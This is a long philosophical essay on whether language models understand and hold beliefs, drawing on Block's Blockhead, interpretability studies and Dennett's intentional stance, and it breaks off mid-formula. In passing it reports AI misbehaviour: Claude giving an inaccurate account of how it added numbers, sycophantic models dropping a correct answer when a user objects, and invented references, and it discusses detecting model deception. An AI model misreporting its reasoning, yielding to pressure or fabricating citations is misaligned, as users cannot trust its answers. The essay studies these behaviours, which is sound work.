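Ned Block pointed out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that the number of conversations people could type in an hour is huge but finite. Suppose a large team of programmers lists them all, keeps those in which the second party's remarks make sense, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would have said, and stores them in a machine. When you type a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When you answer, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

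Philosophers now call this machine Blockhead. It would pass any hour-long test, because the programmers have prepared for everything you could say. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Block compared the machine to a man who seems brilliant at chess because he plays two grandmasters at once and repeats each one's moves against the other. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

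Block allowed that the process could differ from ours. If Martians wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be chauvinist to call them unintelligent because their minds processed information differently. His argument rules out only one kind of process, and he admitted that he couldn't say what "richness" the machine lacked.

A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. One obvious behavioural difference is that the machine cannot respond once the hour is up. Block answered that the programmers could prepare for a test of any given length, and that no person could pass one lasting five hundred years.

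No real language model is Blockhead, which by Block's estimate would have to store about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block was arguing about the concept of intelligence, so he needed only a machine that was logically possible. But he also described a more practical version, with a smaller store of conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's. A sceptic about language models would do better to start from that version, because it is much harder to rule out through conversation.

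Grzankowski (2024), in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, explains why passing a test is better evidence of intelligence in a child than in a model. Researchers at Microsoft had given GPT-4 tasks inspired by psychological research on intelligence, and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. When a child passes such a test, we already know that her brain is much like an adult's, so the best explanation is that she is doing what an adult does. Evolution and anatomy support a weaker version of this inference about crows, but nothing similar supports it for a model trained on much of the internet. Grzankowski thinks researchers should look inside models for states that a model uses because of what those states indicate. He doesn't conclude that models are unintelligent.

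### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz base their account of what to look for on the old idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what gets connected.

Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. "The orange bridge in San Francisco", a photograph of the bridge and its name in Japanese all concern the Golden Gate Bridge. A model that understands this should have one internal representation that responds to all of them. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported such a representation in Claude 3 Sonnet. It was a "feature", meaning a direction in the space of the network's possible activity. The further the activity lay in that direction, the more prominent the bridge was in the text or image.

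The researchers tested the feature in three ways. It responded to descriptions in many languages and to pictures. It responded most strongly only to this bridge, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. It also affected what the model wrote. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The other two tests are still needed because, as Wu points out, forcing a feature far outside its normal range doesn't by itself show everything the model can recognise or infer with it.

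Understanding the state of the world means connecting concepts according to contingent facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball. The internal evidence for this is a learned link through which activity for Jordan produces activity for basketball, and interventions have shown where in the network such links operate. The link is stored, like Blockhead's replies, but one link can serve any sentence that activates the model's representation of Jordan, while Blockhead would need a separate entry for every sentence about him. When a situation changes during a text, the model also has to update its representation, as Othello-GPT does with the board.

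Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that explains them. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 to add numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. 55 + 71 is normally 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13. The training examples were 30% of the possible sums. The network soon got all of these right and nearly all the others wrong, as you would expect if it had memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the same examples, it got nearly all the other sums right too.

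Nanda and colleagues worked out what had changed. The network had come to treat each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers meant turning through one angle and then the other. The wrapping round at 113 then takes care of itself. In simplified form, the network gives each possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* the score

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), summed over several values of k

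where *k* is how many times faster than the slowest circle a given circle turns. The cosine is at its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. The table shows why one circle isn't enough, using 55 + 71 and two speeds chosen for illustration.

| Possible answer | Slow circle (k = 1) | Fast circle (k = 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.44 | 1.44 |
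| 30 | 0.59 | 0.998 | 1.58 |

The numbers 13 and 14 are very close together on the slow circle, and 13 and 30 are very close together on the fast one. A number's positions on both circles together identify it clearly. The real network used five speeds.

The researchers measured how well the network did from memory alone by disabling this mechanism, and how well the mechanism did alone by disabling everything else. The mechanism had formed gradually while the network still relied on memory. The sudden improvement came later, when a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

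Block's argument works better with this network than with his own example. There are only 12,769 possible sums, so anyone could store all the answers in a table. The table and the trained network would give the same answer to every possible sum, so no test of their answers, however long, could tell them apart. Yet the table looks up each answer separately, while the network works it out by a method that explains why the answers are what they are. If that difference matters for understanding, behaviour alone can't settle whether a system understands.

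Beckmann and Queloz say that the network meets the main conditions philosophers have set for understanding why something is so. Many people will find this hard to accept, because a pocket calculator also adds by a general method. One difference is that the network learned its method from examples, while an engineer built the calculator's method into it. But an exact copy of the network would add in the same way without having learned the method itself, so this difference is in how the systems got their methods. Anyone who thinks understanding depends only on what happens inside a system now should either credit the calculator with a little understanding or require more than a general method.

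### How Claude added 36 and 59

Large models are much less tidy than this network. In September 2026 the same two philosophers, Queloz and Beckmann, published a second paper, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, on how models usually do several things at once to produce one answer. They call this polyphony, after music in which several independent voices sound together.

Their clearest example comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used one path that estimated the sum at about 92, from associations with similar sums. Another path looked only at the last digits, 6 and 9, and determined that the answer ends in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. With these two paths alone, the model gets the right answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. An estimate of 89 would have led it to 85. (Beckmann and Queloz's earlier paper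 mentions a further path, which settled the last two digits together.)

Neither path alone is a good way to add, and someone who found only the first might conclude that the model was guessing. Queloz and Beckmann call this inference the heuristic exclusion fallacy. A rough estimate can be part of a reliable method if another part corrects it. As with Block's Martians, the method isn't worse for being unlike the one children learn.

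When researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, however, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method is correct, but the model hadn't used it. A person who adds 60 to 36 and takes away 1 can usually tell you so. In the model, the ability to add and the ability to explain addition seem to depend on separate mechanisms. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached its answer, or of whether it can do what it explains. Queloz and Beckmann interpret potemkin understanding in the same way. GPT-4o could define a rhyme scheme and recognise a failed rhyme, so they think it had part of the understanding but didn't use it when writing.

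A correct answer may also come from a poor method that happened to work. In a 2025 study, a version of GPT-2 learned to sort film reviews reliably into favourable and unfavourable ones, but it did this partly by using actors' names, because some names appeared mostly in favourable reviews. Replacing a name with one associated with the opposite verdict often reversed the model's classification. If a model has both a sound method and a shortcut like this, you can't tell from one correct answer which it will use next.

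Failures are just as hard to interpret. Researchers found that one model had a mechanism that correctly judged whether an argument was logically valid. Other mechanisms responded to whether the statements were plausible, and these could outweigh it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument that apples are institutions than one that apples are fruits. In another study, models that failed to balance brackets had reliable mechanisms for balancing them, but unreliable ones had more influence. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. A sound mechanism can also stay inactive, run out of computation before it finishes, or receive the wrong information, as happened in the taxi network that lost track of its position.

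Models often have more than one good mechanism for a task, so it isn't enough to find one and check whether it is active. When researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a particular task alone, they found several sets that had little in common. If the mechanism you know about is inactive, another may be doing the task just as well.

Queloz and Beckmann say a model understands what it is doing in a given case if the case correctly activates "sound circuitry" and that circuitry controls the output. Sound circuitry is internal machinery that reflects the relevant structure of the subject well enough to do the task reliably. They distinguish the *depth* of a model's understanding, which is how accurate and general the circuitry is, from its *hold*, which is how reliably the model uses it. A model with deep understanding and a weak hold may score the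 same as one with shallow understanding and a firm hold, but the first needs help using the circuitry it already has, while the second needs to learn more about the subject.

Their example of a more general mechanism comes from Llama-3.1-8B. Asked which month is eight months after June, the model converts June to 6, adds 8 and converts 14 to February. It adds with the same 28 neurons it uses for ordinary sums, days of the week and hours. Finding one mechanism behind all these tasks gives us more reason to expect correct answers to new questions than finding a separate trick for each.

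### The doctor's question

Queloz and Beckmann also argue that anyone who relies on a model's answers has to ask whether it understands. They imagine a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling case and gets a surprising diagnosis. To decide whether to trust it, she wants to know whether the model has grasped how the disease's causes, symptoms and treatments fit together or is only repeating medical language.

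A deflationist, who thinks we should describe models only in mathematical or statistical terms, might tell her that the model multiplies matrices and matches patterns. This would be true even if the diagnosis were absurd, so it doesn't help her decide.

The doctor could look at the model's record instead. Suppose two models each diagnose 95% of test cases correctly. One makes its mistakes at random. The other uses a shortcut that works for every common disease but fails for the rare ones, which make up the remaining 5% of cases. The doctor consults a model only when a case puzzles her, so the second might be wrong almost every time she needs it. She could check how the models did on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the diagnosis she is trying to make.

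So the doctor asks about the process behind the model's answer: whether the diagnosis depends on the causes of the disease, whether it would stay the same if the wording changed, and whether it fits what the model says about treatment. Philosophers have used each of these criteria to explain what understanding is. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the doctor is now using the concept of understanding under another name.

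Anthropic's 2025 study contains a case close to hers. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which other symptom to ask about. Its first choice was disturbed vision and its second was protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt hadn't named. The researchers found that the symptoms in the prompt activated a representation of preeclampsia, which activated representations of its other symptoms. The model could have given the same answers without this step, because the words often appear together. But when the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia representation, the model's first choice became loss of appetite, which fits a bile duct problem, the rival diagnosis.

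This is the information the doctor wanted, and it is good evidence for this kind of diagnosis in this kind of case. It is also the kind of evidence Titus asks for, because what the representation stands for helps explain the answer. But the doctor couldn't have got it herself, and nobody can yet trace everything that happens in the largest models. Queloz and Beckmann suggest easier checks, such as trying unfamiliar cases and seeing whether the answer changes when it should and only then.

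It seems that a deflationist can accept all of this and still refuse to use the word "understanding". A pilot has to know whether an altimeter is responding to the plane's height or to a change in the weather, but nobody says that an altimeter understands height. Similarly, the deflationist can say that some models reliably track the structure of a disease and others don't, and that doctors should trust only the ones that do.

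Queloz and Beckmann think that anyone who says this has conceded the debate. She has certainly conceded that "it only matches patterns" is not a reason to distrust every model equally. But the word "understands" also implies things she hasn't accepted. If a colleague understands preeclampsia, the doctor can expect that colleague to explain how she reached her diagnosis and to notice other people's mistakes. Queloz and Beckmann warn that these expectations are unsafe for a model, and they propose to keep the word but change what we infer from it. A deflationist can answer that a busy doctor will go on making the old inferences, so a duller phrase would be safer. The two sides disagree about which word will mislead people less, and neither needs to deny any finding about what happens inside the model.

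Trust doesn't always depend on the inner process either. Mathematicians can rely on a proof that Lean has checked without knowing how the model found it, and the doctor can check the model's answer by testing her patient's urine for protein. The argument is strongest when nobody can check the answer before acting on it. It has no force against Searle, who could agree that the doctor should trust the model and still deny that it understands the disease.

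### From using a map to learning a new one

The mechanisms described so far all formed during training. Beckmann and Queloz call the understanding these mechanisms provide "crystallized" and distinguish it from "fluid" understanding, which is working out a new principle when a new problem requires it. Wu asks more precisely which abilities can be inferred from which evidence.

The two systems described earlier share a map of six places, but only one of the systems can map a new environment. Both search the map by examining the neighbours of the starting place, then the neighbours' neighbours, and so on. Anyone who knows this can prove that both will find the shortest route between any two places, including routes that nobody has asked for. But the proof can't show which system can make new maps, because both use the same search method. The system that can't make them may once have been able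 to, and lost the ability while keeping the map.

The proof about routes shows what the search method will do when a system uses it. Applying the proof to a language model also requires assuming that the model uses that method, and a model with several competing mechanisms may not use its best one. Evidence that a model has a sound mechanism therefore supports predictions about new questions only if there is also evidence about how reliably the model uses it.

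Wu also distinguishes ways of learning that are easily confused. For example, a device might have any combination of a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge, which gives sixteen possibilities. The rule for belonging to a category might be "a charge, and either a trigger or a gate". One system can apply any such rule once someone states it, but can't work it out from labelled examples, even when only one rule fits them. A second system can work it out from the examples. A third can too if others choose the examples, but when allowed to ask sixteen questions of its own, it asks about the same useless combination every time. A system that learns the rule perfectly may still lose it when its memory is cleared.

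These distinctions lead to a table with five rows, given here in simplified wording.

| What researchers have established | What this supports | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses a representation that follows one thing through different presentations | It recognises that thing across those presentations | It can learn to distinguish new things |
| It applies a rule or map by a method that works under known conditions | It can answer new questions within those conditions | It can discover such a rule or map |
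| It repeatedly learns from complete descriptions | It can learn what someone spells out for it | It can learn from examples alone |
| It repeatedly learns from sufficient observations | It can learn from observations of that kind | It can decide what to observe |
| It keeps and reuses what it has learned after certain interruptions | It can do so after those interruptions | It can do so for longer, or without the same support |

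The rows don't rank systems by intelligence, since a system might make excellent maps and forget each one within the hour. Wu puts the Golden Gate Bridge feature in the first row and the network that adds modulo 113 in the second. A system that has reached the second column could also do what is in the third, but showing that would take separate evidence.

The freelance projects that Claude Fable 5.2 completed successfully in the Remote Labor Index may not show that it can learn a new job, because many of them may have needed only skills it already had. Those projects would be indirect evidence for the second row, since a score doesn't identify the method the model used. If a client's brief explained a procedure that was new to the model, success would be evidence for the third row. To test the fourth, a client could supply ten pieces of earlier work and ask for an eleventh in the same style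 without describing the style. To test the fifth, the client could come back a month later with a similar project and no samples.

It also matters which system passes. Wu makes this point about programs that solve puzzles by having a model propose rules and ordinary code test them, where the success belongs to the whole program. Similarly, if the harness saved Claude's notes on the client's style and supplied them a month later, the agent as a whole would have retained what it learned. The client would have to remove the notes to test the network alone, and even then the network might fail only because it had nowhere to write things down.

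## When does the intentional stance explain a model better than the design stance?

Most people who rely on a model can't examine what happens inside it. They predict its behavior much as they would a colleague's, by asking what it knows and what it is trying to achieve. Interpretationists think that if this method predicts well enough, the model has the beliefs and goals people attribute to it. On this view, as Dennett put it, having a belief is like having style or talent. Realists think it is more like having a virus, an internal fact that observers can often guess from the symptoms.

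Dennett denied that beliefs exist only in the observer's mind, though the comparison with style makes it sound as if they do. His reasons matter here because people so readily see minds in machines.

### Patterns in noise

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) began with pictures made of 900 dots. A program had printed five black bars in each picture, then switched the colour of some dots at random. Sending someone an exact copy by giving the colour of every dot takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). You could instead say "ten black, ten white, and so on" and list the exceptions. By Dennett's definition, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than a bit-by-bit copy, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

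Giving the position of one exception takes about 10 bits, so a plain list stops saving space at around 90 exceptions. A cleverer code does better. If a share *n* of the dots have the wrong colour, the best code needs on average about

900 × [−n log₂ n − (1 − n) log₂(1 − n)] bits

plus a few more to describe the bars.

| Dots with the wrong colour | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
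| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

People can still see the bars when a quarter of the dots are wrong, so a pattern can be real and very noisy. Different people can also use the same pattern differently. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects it to fail fairly often. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but has to work harder for each prediction. Both get rich if they allow for their errors when they choose their odds.

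Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are a noisy pattern of this kind in what people do. Astrologers also describe patterns in people's lives, but those patterns don't help anyone win bets. If beliefs were merely a popular fiction, bets based on them should do no better.

His other example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, turns on if exactly three are, and otherwise turns off. From the physical stance, you can predict the whole grid perfectly with this one rule. But some groups of five cells, called gliders, move diagonally across the grid, and in principle one could build a chess-playing computer out of gliders and similar parts, using about 10 trillion cells. Someone who recognised it as a chess player could predict its next move by working out a good move for White. Anyone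 else, with the same data, would have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, and could get every cell right without noticing that there was a game.

Dennett called his position mild realism. It is mild because two interpreters might predict the same person's behavior equally well overall and still disagree about what she will do next, even on important matters. He thought there might then be no further fact about which of them had described her real beliefs.

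### How good an explanation has to be

Lederman and Mahowald set out three criteria for when beliefs and desires explain behaviour well. The explanation should be accurate, so its predictions should be mostly right. It should be powerful, making predictions about many circumstances that we can specify independently. It should also be tractable, so that people can easily work out what it predicts. Its overall performance is what counts, and how good it has to be may depend on the rival explanations.

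Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is easy but predicts almost nothing, because the only sign that the apple wants to fall is that it falls. Gravity takes more calculation but predicts far more. But if a friend buys a coffee because she wants one and thinks the café is the best place to get it, you can predict that she won't want another after several cups, and that she may well want one tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate in principle, but nobody could use it to predict when she will want coffee.

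ELIZA fails the test even if it fools somebody for an hour. Lederman and Mahowald describe it, a little loosely, as a lookup table, though it actually matched patterns. Someone who knows its rules can predict its replies, including mistakes that nobody who followed the conversation would make. The user may sincerely think that beliefs best explain what ELIZA writes, but she is wrong. So under interpretationism, a belief isn't real just because somebody finds it natural to ascribe one.

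They imagine giving a language model a prompt that says Lu is a professor of French history. Asked what Lu is like, the model might write that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. You could predict much of this by supposing that the model believes the prompt and has some general beliefs about professors. If it then adds, on no evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, you can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. But if its further answers about Lu contradicted one another wildly, you could no longer predict them by ascribing beliefs about Lu to the model. If that happened on every subject, an interpretationist would conclude that the model had no beliefs.

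A system can have beliefs even if its beliefs and desires don't explain everything it does. People's beliefs and desires don't explain why they shiver or make slips of the tongue, but nobody concludes from this that people have no beliefs.

Lederman and Mahowald compare this explanation with one that starts from the model's weights and training text. That comparison is too easy, because nobody can predict an answer by working through billions of weights. A coarse version of the design stance is a more serious rival, because anyone can use it to predict that the model will write whatever usually comes next in texts of this kind.

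### Bob, BOT and Burundi

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) urges people to keep reminding themselves of this description. In his example, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so she also asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering system built on a language model, and it gives the same answer. The example raises the question of whether Bob and BOT both knew the answer.

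In Shanahan's example, Alice asks both Bob and BOT, a question-answering system built on a language model, which country is south of Rwanda. Bob understands that Alice asked him a question and that his answer will affect what she believes. He could also check his answer on a map or argue about it with a friend. BOT's developers have put a short sample dialogue before Alice's question, and the model produces a likely continuation. Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is a likely next word is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Similarly, a model may predict that "little" comes after "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

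Shanahan thinks it is a category mistake to say that the bare model believes anything. It does make sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but he thinks a system as simple as BOT has none, because it can't compare its words with the world. Alice can still say casually that BOT knew, just as people say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park. He doesn't rule out that it could be right to describe some system based on a language model as having beliefs.

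This argument is weaker where it concerns what a model "really" does. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin argues that a complete description of a model's calculations doesn't make a psychological one unnecessary, though people often infer that it does. He draws on the neuroscientist David Marr's 1982 distinction between three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. For the human sense of temperature, one level describes its purpose, which is to detect when it is too hot or too cold. The next describes the procedure, which compares signals from warm and cold sensors. The lowest describes the nerves that carry it out. These descriptions don't compete, and Shevlin argues that a psychological description needn't compete with any of them either. For example, Bob can know where Burundi is even though a neuroscientist could describe everything that happens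 in his brain without mentioning Burundi.

van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, add that "it only predicts the next word" leaves out the representations that a network forms in order to predict well. They also cite Othello-GPT, which learned to represent the board from lists of moves alone.

None of this answers Shanahan's point about checking, which is about what the whole system can do. But he wrote that a system would have to be more than a simple conversational agent to meet outside standards of truth, and many systems now are. An agent can look up a map, find that its first answer was wrong and correct it. Shanahan's argument gives no reason to deny beliefs to a system that reliably revises its answers when it finds such evidence, and we can test whether a given system does this.

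Shanahan's advice had become more relaxed by 2023. Shevlin reports that Shanahan and colleagues proposed treating a chatbot as though it were playing a role, so that people could use words like "believes" and "wants" to predict its behavior without taking them literally. They avoided making strong claims about whether it had any underlying mental states.

### Concepts that depend on how a system works

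Shevlin thinks the critics are right about some mental concepts. About 4% of people report having no mental images. Many of them can still work out whether two drawings show the same object from different angles, a task that others do by picturing the object turning. We say that they do this without a mental image, rather than with a different kind of image, so our concept of a mental image depends on how the mind does the task. Shevlin calls such concepts deep, and he counts nausea as another. He wouldn't expect a machine to have nausea unless it closely copied human physiology.

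Belief and desire are relatively shallow, in his terms, because we ascribe them based on what someone tends to do over time, usually without knowing anything about the mechanism. We make similar distinctions elsewhere in ordinary language. We say that aeroplanes fly, although they don't flap their wings, but we don't say that submarines swim.

The distinction also explains why we should be more suspicious of a model's reports of its own feelings than of its answers about geography. People often write about their feelings, so a model trained on their writing would produce sentences like "I feel sad" whether or not it felt anything. We therefore don't need the feeling to explain the sentences. By contrast, people's writing about Burundi explains how the model got its information, as an atlas might explain how Bob got his, which is no reason to deny that either of them has it.

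### Three answers from both stances

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asked ChatGPT where the novelist Honoré de Balzac got married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome that day, where the bride was, and where Sally should go if she wants to visit the town where Balzac, her favourite author, married. Every answer fitted a wedding in Berdychiv. You could have predicted the gist of them all by ascribing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married there, along with some general knowledge about weddings. Frankish argues that from the design stance you could predict only that it would reply appropriately. You could predict the same of a model that had learned a language you can't read, without knowing what it would write.

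A defender of the design stance might predict where Sally should go by saying that ChatGPT was built to write what a well-informed person would write. But to make that prediction, they have to work out what such a person would believe and infer, which means taking the intentional stance toward an imaginary writer. I think the intentional stance clearly works better in this case, at least within a conversation, since ChatGPT put the wedding in Paris on another of Frankish's trials.

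Suppose you ask a model with no web access for an article about scalded milk in Victorian kitchens. It gives an author, a title, a journal and page numbers, but no such article exists. If the model believes the article exists, you should expect it to name the same author when you ask again in a new conversation. If it is bluffing, you should expect it to avoid inventing details you can check in seconds.

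The design stance explains this case better. References appear constantly in the training text and have a rigid form, so the model has learned that form well. The training text contains little about this subject, so the model spreads its probabilities over many plausible names, and sampling picks one. From this you can predict that the reference will look right, that invented references will be more common on obscure subjects, and that a second request may well produce a different author. But once the article is in the conversation, the intentional stance becomes useful again. If you ask what the article argues, the model will probably continue as though the article existed, just as it would put Lu's office in Cambridge.

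The third case is an answer that changes when the user objects. A model correctly names Burundi, the user writes "I don't think that's right", and the model apologises and names Tanzania instead. AI researchers call this sycophancy. If the objection persuaded the model, a good reason should change its answer more often than a bare complaint does, and it should rely on the new answer for the rest of the conversation. If it still believes the answer is Burundi but wants to please the user, it should go back to Burundi when pleasing her no longer requires saying Tanzania, for instance if she asks it to mark a pupil's geography test.

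From the design stance, a model agrees with users because raters liked answers that agreed with them, so training made agreement more probable. This explanation shows developers what to change, and it predicts that the model will give way across unrelated subjects, even when an objection contains no reasons.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, suggest a way to tell such explanations apart. They describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If the owner is clearly sceptical and the dog keeps whining the same way, a learned habit is more likely. Similarly, if a model gives way even to a user who has said she hates being agreed with, it probably isn't trying to please her. Without such a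 test, the design stance is the safer guide to when the model will give way, because the intentional stance's predictions depend on which motive we assume.

### Using both stances at once

It is fine to mix the stances, and people often do. We might say that a friend went to the café because she wanted coffee, and that her hands shook afterwards because of the caffeine. Similarly, we can use the model's training to explain how the reference to the invented article arose, and attribute a belief to the model to predict what it will write about the article next.

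Someone who can always switch stances can explain away every bad answer as a side effect of training. Jones avoided this problem by deciding, before he placed his bets, how often he expected to be wrong. Someone who ascribes beliefs to a model could likewise say in advance on which subjects and after which prompts she expects those ascriptions to fail.

Which stance is more useful also depends on one's purpose. Someone asking ChatGPT about Balzac wants to know what it will write, and a developer wants to know how to stop it from inventing references. Van Dijk and colleagues make a similar point about scientists, who may reasonably decline to attribute mental states to models because they want a theory that also fits what is known about brains. But van Dijk and colleagues say that the decision depends on how useful the attribution is to us, not on whether the system actually has mental states.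 Dennett made the stronger claim that the predictions succeed because the pattern is there.

### Beliefs that change with the prompt

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind share Dennett's practical view of belief. They were looking for clear examples of AI systems deliberately deceiving people, to test methods of detecting deception. To label an example as deception, they had to know what the model believed, which was harder than it would be with an animal.

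Beliefs, desires and actions are linked, so if you know two of them, you can often work out the third. A hungry dog that walks past an unguarded steak probably hasn't noticed it. We can infer this because we know roughly what animals want, which is mostly to eat, escape, fight and mate. Nobody has a comparable list for language models, so an observer has to guess at a model's beliefs and desires together.

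A model's apparent beliefs also change easily. In one experiment, researchers gave Google's Gemini an opening instruction that said it was Alibaba's Qwen. Gemini then answered as Qwen, and the researchers found it very difficult to make it stop. They concluded that the instruction had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. Obedience seemed less likely, because telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

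Another prompt, from a published test of honesty, cast the model as a secret service agent who was guarding documents under the White House and had to keep quiet about an incident. The user, as the President, asked whether the documents were secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro promised that they were, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel and described its own posture. The test would count this as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was in that situation. When they told Gemini after prompts from this test that it could stop role-playing, it almost always did.

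So a description of a situation can change what a model believes, or it can give the model a part to play, and its next sentence may be the same either way. (Whether the beliefs then belong to the model or to the character is a further question.)

Changing a belief easily is not always a fault. It may be quite reasonable for Gemini to accept a developer's instructions saying that it is Qwen, because it has no memory of its makers and such instructions are usually reliable about which product it is. A user sounding doubtful is not a similarly good reason to give up the answer "Burundi". Whether a model's answers change in response to evidence matters more than how often they change.

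Smith and colleagues also point out that it is hard to tell whether a chatbot is lying. The best evidence that someone is lying is often that she acts against what she says, but a chatbot can only produce more words. They suggest that agents may be easier to interpret, because agents also act. If a coding agent writes that a file is safe to delete but makes a backup first, the backup is evidence that it is less sure than it claimed.

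The same change matters for desires. Frankish argues that we should ascribe no more attitudes than we need for prediction. For a chess computer, we need to ascribe only the desire to play chess. For a language model, he thinks we need only the desire to play what he calls the chat game, in which the player produces replies that are cooperative by human standards. On this view, ChatGPT has millions of beliefs but never really warns or advises anyone, because it has no desire to. Frankish credits people with more desires because their talk is connected to a great deal of other behaviour. Agents that edit files and run programs now have some other behaviour too. To predict what such an agent will do when a program fails, you need to know what task it is pursuing, which you can't infer from a desire to chat.

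### Is being predictable enough?

A realist can accept all these predictions and still deny that a model has any beliefs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are structured representations in the head that cause what people do, and that talk of beliefs predicts behaviour so well because these representations exist. But something without such representations might be equally predictable. Blockhead, Block's imaginary machine, only looks up its replies in a stored list covering every possible conversation, yet you could predict them by asking what Aunt Bertha believes.

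Dennett answered Fodor that the order we find in someone's behaviour needn't copy a similar order inside. The shape of a bird's wing fits the principles of aerodynamics, although they aren't written anywhere in the bird. He also held that beliefs, understood this way, do have effects. A "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw more people in New York than in Tokyo. The beliefs the sign produces predict the size of the crowd better than the colour of its letters does.

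Lederman and Mahowald add that ancient people correctly ascribed beliefs to one another despite being badly wrong about how bodies work. That is true, but it doesn't refute the realist. Ancient people also correctly identified water without knowing any chemistry, and Putnam's XYZ, which looks just like water, wouldn't be water. Belief might likewise depend on an inner structure that nobody knew about.

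Blockhead is a harder case for an interpretationist. By Dennett's 1981 definition it seems to be a believer, and some interpretationists may accept that. I think a better reply is that the pattern in its answers belongs to Aunt Bertha, because the programmers chose every line by asking what she would say. The realist can then argue that the pattern in a model's answers belongs to the people who wrote its training text. But the programmers had considered each of Blockhead's replies in advance, whereas it is very unlikely that anyone had ever considered where Sally should go, so the model itself had to connect the wedding with her journey.

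Realists also disagree about which inner structure matters. Shevlin discusses one account on which evidence against a belief must make the believer feel bad, and on which beliefs grow stronger with repetition. Language models probably fail that test. But the account is about human belief in particular, and Shevlin suggests looking for a more general kind of belief that people and models might share. Biologists say that both humans and insects see, even though the light-detecting cells in their eyes respond in opposite electrical directions. A chess computer's "beliefs" would probably not count as this general kind, because they are useful only within the game, while a language model can combine what it has learned about very different subjects.

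The dispute also extends to what exactly a model believes. Frankish considers the possibility that ChatGPT has a belief about the sentence "Balzac was married in Berdychiv", that it is a good one to use in replies, rather than a belief about Balzac. He suspects that both versions would predict the same answers, in which case he would treat them as two descriptions of the same thing. A realist would say that at most one of them is right, and could look for evidence inside the network. If researchers changed the network's representation of where the wedding took place, and its answers about Sally's journey changed in both French and English, a belief about one English sentence would not easily explain the result.

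## Can the choice between the stances be measured?

People have so far judged from examples whether a belief or a training process better explains an answer, and their judgements differ. Some researchers have tried to replace these judgements with a calculation.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing any system that receives inputs and produces outputs. To describe it as a "device", you give a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs. To describe it as an "agent", you give a goal and predict that the system will do whatever best achieves it.

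The agent description is a formal version of the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues match the device description to the physical stance, and say in a footnote that they ignore the design stance. But they describe devices with rules such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right", not with physics. The device description therefore also roughly matches the design stance, although such a rule doesn't assume that anyone built the system to follow it.

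They start from three of Dennett's examples. You could say that a stone wants to reach the ground, but this doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws predict the curve directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the room is colder than the setting" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple. Their game-playing computer is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game go. One of its networks plays well by reacting to the current position, without searching ahead. This network can be described as a device made up of a huge list of seemingly arbitrary weights, or as an agent that wants to win at go.

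Under this approach, a system that only reacts can still be an agent, so a language model could be one even though it only turns a prompt into probabilities.

### Ten moves on a grid

A simple description may predict badly, so simplicity can't be the only test. Bayes' theorem takes both simplicity and accuracy into account. If "agent" and "device" are equally likely at the start, then

P(agent | moves) = A / (A + D)

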